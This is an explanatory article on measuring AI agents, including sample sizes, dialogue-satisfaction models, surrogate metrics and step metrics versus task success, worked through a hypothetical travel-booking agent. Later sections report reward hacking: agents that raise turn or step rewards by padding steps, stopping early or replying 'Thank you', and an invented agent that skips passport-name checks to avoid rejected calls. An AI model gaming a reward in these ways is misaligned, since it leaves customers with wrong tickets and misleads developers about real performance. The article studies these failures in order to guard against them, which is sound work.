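T is the number of tasks and n is the number of attempts at each. V is the variance in true success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent's success rate averages 70% across tasks, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then V is 0.09 and W is 0.12. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors.

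| Tasks | Attempts at each | Conversations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.4 points |
| 200 | 8 | 1,600 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | ±2.2 points |

For the same number of conversations, new tasks make the average more precise than repeated attempts at the same tasks do. But writing 1,600 good tasks is a lot of work, and one attempt per task can't measure consistency, so the company chooses 200 tasks with eight attempts each. These margins are realistic. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 68.1%, with a margin of about 6.8 points, on 104 travel tasks with 20 attempts each.

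If the new version completes 72 of the 200 tasks on all eight attempts, its pass^8 is 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 43%. The success rate for each group of 50 tasks has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop from 85% on the shortest tasks to 50% on the longest, but not a drop of five points.

Both versions attempt the same tasks, so the company should compare them task by task. If the true improvement varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin for the average difference is about 3.2 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would double that margin.

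Next, the company repeats the test on the new version but replaces its flight search with a list of correct flights. If success rises from 70% to 82%, a better search could add about 12 points, and the other 18 points of failure need a different fix. The tests of the two versions and this extra test take 4,800 conversations, which would cost about $2,900 at τ-bench's 2024 price.

The company then recruits 150 people who are planning a real trip. Each writes a request, and the agent and a human travel clerk each prepare an itinerary for it. The traveller sees the two itineraries in random order and in the same format, and says whether they would book each one. Suppose the travellers accept 60% of the agent's itineraries and 80% of the clerk's. The agent's acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Fussy travellers alone couldn't explain the agent's result,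 because the same people accepted more of the clerk's itineraries.

If the new version still looks promising, the company randomly assigns 1,500 customers to the old version and 1,500 to the new one. A customer counts as a success if they complete the trip they wanted without needing staff to correct a booking. If the success rates are 60% for the old version and 65% for the new one, the improvement is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

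Even if none of the 1,500 customers with the new version gets a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date, such errors could still affect up to one customer in 500. At 100,000 bookings a year, that rate would leave 200 people with useless tickets, so the company should keep checking a random sample of bookings after the launch.

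## When can a cheap step metric stand in for the goal?

The travel company's plan needs 4,800 test conversations, 150 travellers and 3,000 customers, which is far too much to repeat for every small change to the agent. Between full tests, its developers need a metric that is easier to measure, such as the share of the agent's calls that the booking system accepts. Whether they can trust this metric depends on its *predictive validity*, which is how well it forecasts the goal metric for systems or changes that haven't yet been tested on the goal.

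### Learning the weights from users

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to build such a forecast for telephone dialogue systems:

1. People carry out set tasks with the systems, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan.
2. The tester scores task success by comparing the details exchanged in each call (cities, time of day, departure time) with the correct ones.
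3. The tester counts costs, such as the number of utterances and the number spent on repairing misunderstandings.
4. Each caller rates their satisfaction.
5. A linear regression finds the weights that best predict satisfaction from success and costs.
6. The tester applies the weights to new calls without asking the callers anything.

The success score corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (share of details correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

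The forecast is then:

performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

Here α and the w's are the fitted weights, and the c's are the costs. N puts every measure on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data on 16 callers. Agent A confirmed each detail separately, while Agent B confirmed them while asking the next question. A got more details right (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but its callers spent far longer on repairs. In the regression, success had a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78, so B scored higher overall. The regression accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction.

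Real callers' satisfaction was harder to predict. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) applied the method to 1,904 calls from the travel-planning programme that Sanders and Le also studied. The formula accounted for 38% of the variation in satisfaction in 2000 and 27% in 2001. The four most important factors were much the same in both years, but the weight on call duration went from −0.15 to −0.44.

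The 2001 formula also gave more weight to the number of words the system spoke per turn (0.41) than to task completion (0.32). Long turns may just have been more common in calls that got as far as an itinerary, so the higher weight doesn't mean a wordier system would please callers.

Findings differ on how well prediction models carry over to new systems. *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE* (Walker, Kamm and Litman, 2000) found that its models carried over well across three systems. *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems* (Möller, 2005) found that changing the users or the system's settings significantly affected the predictions.

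Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller (2010), in *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts*, trained other kinds of statistical model on one of three collections of calls, to public transport lines, a restaurant guide or a smart home, then tested them on all three. The correlations between the models' predictions and users' ratings ranged from −0.24 to 0.51. The worst model had learned from only 45 calls. Pooling the three collections gave correlations of 0.42 to 0.46, but the researchers considered even the best results too low for practical use.

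Average ratings are easier to predict than ratings of single calls. In *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, Engelbrecht and Möller (2007) predicted ratings from people whose calls the model had not seen. The model explained only 20% of the variation in ratings in one experiment and 24% in the other. Yet its predicted averages correctly showed that ratings fell quickly once a smart-home system recognised fewer than 73% of words. They also showed that restaurant callers disliked a synthetic voice, but missed the difference between two human voices. The model was trained on other people's calls to the same system versions, so these results don't show that it could predict ratings for a new version.

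### A better score and a worse result

Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about, such as tumour growth instead of death from cancer. Under a strict standard that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, quoted in *Informed decision-making*, a test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The surrogate must therefore capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help predict the outcome.

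Few surrogates clearly meet this standard, and a surrogate that meets it for one treatment can fail for another. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with a higher risk of death from heart disease. Later trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment does harm even though it improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes.

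The same thing could happen to the travel company. Suppose its developers train the agent to make fewer calls that the booking system rejects. The agent learns to fill in forms more carefully, but also to skip a passport-name check that often returns an error. The developers run each version on 1,000 requests.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no rejected calls | 600 | 800 |
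| Success rate in those runs | 80% | 60% |
| Success rate in the other runs | 30% | 20% |
| Success rate overall | 60% | 52% |

With either version, runs without rejected calls succeed far more often than runs with them. The new version has more runs without rejected calls, but it completes fewer tasks because it issues more tickets in the wrong name. The step metric fails Prentice's standard because the chance that a run without rejected calls succeeds still depends on the version.

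*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. A higher surrogate must be associated with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and the treatment must not worsen outcomes among cases with the same surrogate value. The new agent meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Developers can't check the third condition from step scores alone, because it concerns task success.

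Skipping the name check does direct harm, but the paradox can arise in other ways. Easy requests may produce both fewer rejected calls and more successes, so the two would go together even if rejected calls did no harm. A change may also remove rejected calls from easy requests that would have succeeded anyway, while making hard requests fail.

### Forecasting with several measurements

Economists face a similar problem when they want to estimate a policy's effect years before the results are in. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the *surrogate index*, which combines several early measurements into one forecast. Researchers use old data to estimate the long-term outcome for each pattern of early results. They then run a new experiment, record only the early results, and compare the average forecasts for the treatment and control groups.

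*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions needed for early measurements to stand in for later results. The new experiment must assign people to groups fairly, the early measurements must capture the treatment's whole effect, and the relationship between early and late results must be the same in the old and new data.

If an index was built on the old travel agent using only rejected calls, it would predict a success rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% for the new agent. The actual rate is 52%. Also measuring whether the agent checked the passport name would improve the prediction, but the developers would have to think of measuring it.

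A surrogate index can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index's forecasts with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. However, targeting customers based on their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

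Reversals are probably rare among ordinary product changes. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) brought together 26 experts from online platforms and universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. The paper cites a Netflix analysis of 200 A/B tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

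Early results do sometimes reverse. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The evidence that early results hold up also mostly compares early and later readings of the same metric. The share of accepted calls and task success are different metrics, so they could move in opposite directions more often.

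### Why a high correlation across agents isn't enough

Developers often defend a step metric by showing that agents with higher step scores also complete more tasks. These comparisons tend to include few agents. EVA-Bench's result for key entities came from seven agents, and the OpenCUA comparison had five with scores on both tests. Even with eight agents, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.98.

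The agents also tend to differ enormously in ability, which almost any metric would pick up. Here are eight invented ones:

| Agent | Step accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 62% |
| B | 94% | 58% |
| C | 93% | 64% |
| D | 92% | 60% |
| E | 85% | 40% |
| F | 78% | 28% |
| G | 70% | 15% |
| H | 60% | 5% |

The linear correlation is 0.98 across all eight agents but zero among the top four. Step accuracy is therefore a good basis for rejecting agent H, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between A and C, which is the choice they would actually face. In the driving comparison by Wang and colleagues, the rank correlation drops from 0.90 across all eight methods to 0.6 among the four with the best open-loop scores, although four methods are too few to measure it well.

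If agents scatter equally around the trend at every level of ability, a standard formula gives the expected drop:

correlation in the group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the overall correlation and u is the spread of step scores within the group divided by their overall spread. With r = 0.90, the correlation within a group is 0.46 if the group has a quarter of the overall spread, and 0.20 if it has a tenth.

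Strong agents tend to be good at everything, so even a high correlation between step score and task success among the best agents would not show that raising the step score raises task success. To test whether the step score can stand in for the goal metric, developers have to compare how much each past modification changed one with how much it changed the other.

Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo took 39 past A/B tests and used clicks recorded under the old recommender to estimate how much each new version would change clicks (*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, 2018). They weighted each click by how much more or less often the new version would show the same list of products, so a click on a list it would show twice as often counted double. Some weights were so large that the result depended on a handful of clicks, so the researchers capped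 them at 100.

With the cap alone, the estimates correlated at −0.15 with the measured changes and missed 64% of the real improvements. The cap removes credit from recommendations that the new version makes much more often, which are the ones most likely to show its benefits. The best of three corrections raised the correlation to 0.49 and cut the missed improvements to 16%. Even the corrected estimates only forecast clicks, which may not reflect what users want.

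### When the metric becomes the target

A metric can pass all these tests and then fail because developers start to optimise it. *Goodhart's law* holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. There are usually several ways to raise a score, and the past link between the score and the goal reflects only the ways that earlier systems used.

In an example from a participant in the workshop by Sigerson and colleagues, people who use a service seven days after a change may also tend to use it after 60 days. But if the company sends everyone a notification every seven days, it can raise activity on day 7 without giving anyone a better reason to stay.

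Reinforcement learning makes this problem more likely because it strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with one reward for the finished task and another for the quality of each turn. The turn rewards encouraged sensible habits such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the work. After the 30th training update, the turn reward kept rising but the reward for finished tasks fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. One possible explanation in the paper is that the agent used up its limited turns on these habits.

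The researchers then reduced the weight of the turn reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The resulting agent averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained only on finished tasks. The turn rewards therefore no longer hurt performance, but there was little sign of a lasting benefit.

How a reward combines step scores also matters. An average can hide one fatal mistake, as it did in the conversations that Komma and colleagues scored turn by turn. A model can therefore raise its reward by adding trivial but correct steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward with 40% of its weight on the average step score led models to write more and more steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports the opposite problem, where a scoring method that penalised answers with more steps taught the model to put everything into one very large step. In another case, the model learned to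 reply with irrelevant text such as "Thank you."

The remedy in *Stop Summation* is to add a reward for correct final answers, but one run that added this reward and doubled the step rewards still collapsed. *GUI-Libra* had some success by instead penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The reward may not reveal such a failure. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model's reward stayed at about 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

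### Checking a step metric before relying on it

Sigerson and colleagues concluded that nobody can validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. For an agent, this means running some complete tasks. The travel company could check its rejected-call metric as follows:

1. **Choose the decision.** The company might want to know which changes to the agent's instructions deserve a full test. A metric that works for this may not work for comparing different models.
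2. **Collect past changes.** It gathers about 30 changes of that kind and runs the versions before and after each one on complete tasks. It includes changes that made the agent worse, which are easy to overlook because companies tend to abandon them early.
3. **Use separate tasks for the two scores.** It measures the change in rejected calls on one random half of the tasks and the change in task success on the other half. If both scores came from the same runs, a lucky set of easy conversations would improve both and create a link where none exists.
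4. **Count correct decisions.** If the metric picks the better version in 27 of 30 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The company also checks whether it could do as well by spending the same money on a small number of complete tasks. Platforms often find that an early reading of the goal metric itself is hard to beat.
5. **Look at the type of error.** If the metric only decides which changes get a full test, a wrong approval wastes one test, but a wrong rejection can lose an improvement for good. If the company wants to release changes without a full test, wrong approvals matter more because customers will bear the cost.
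6. **Keep testing a random sample.** The sample has to include some changes that the metric rejected, or the company will never discover what it is missing.

The company should repeat the check when it changes the underlying model, starts serving different customers or uses the metric for a new kind of change. It should also do so when the leading versions have nearly equal step scores, since the earlier result may have depended on much larger differences. If developers train the agent on the metric, they need to run complete tasks at intervals throughout training and keep the version that completes the most tasks, even if a later one has fewer rejected calls.
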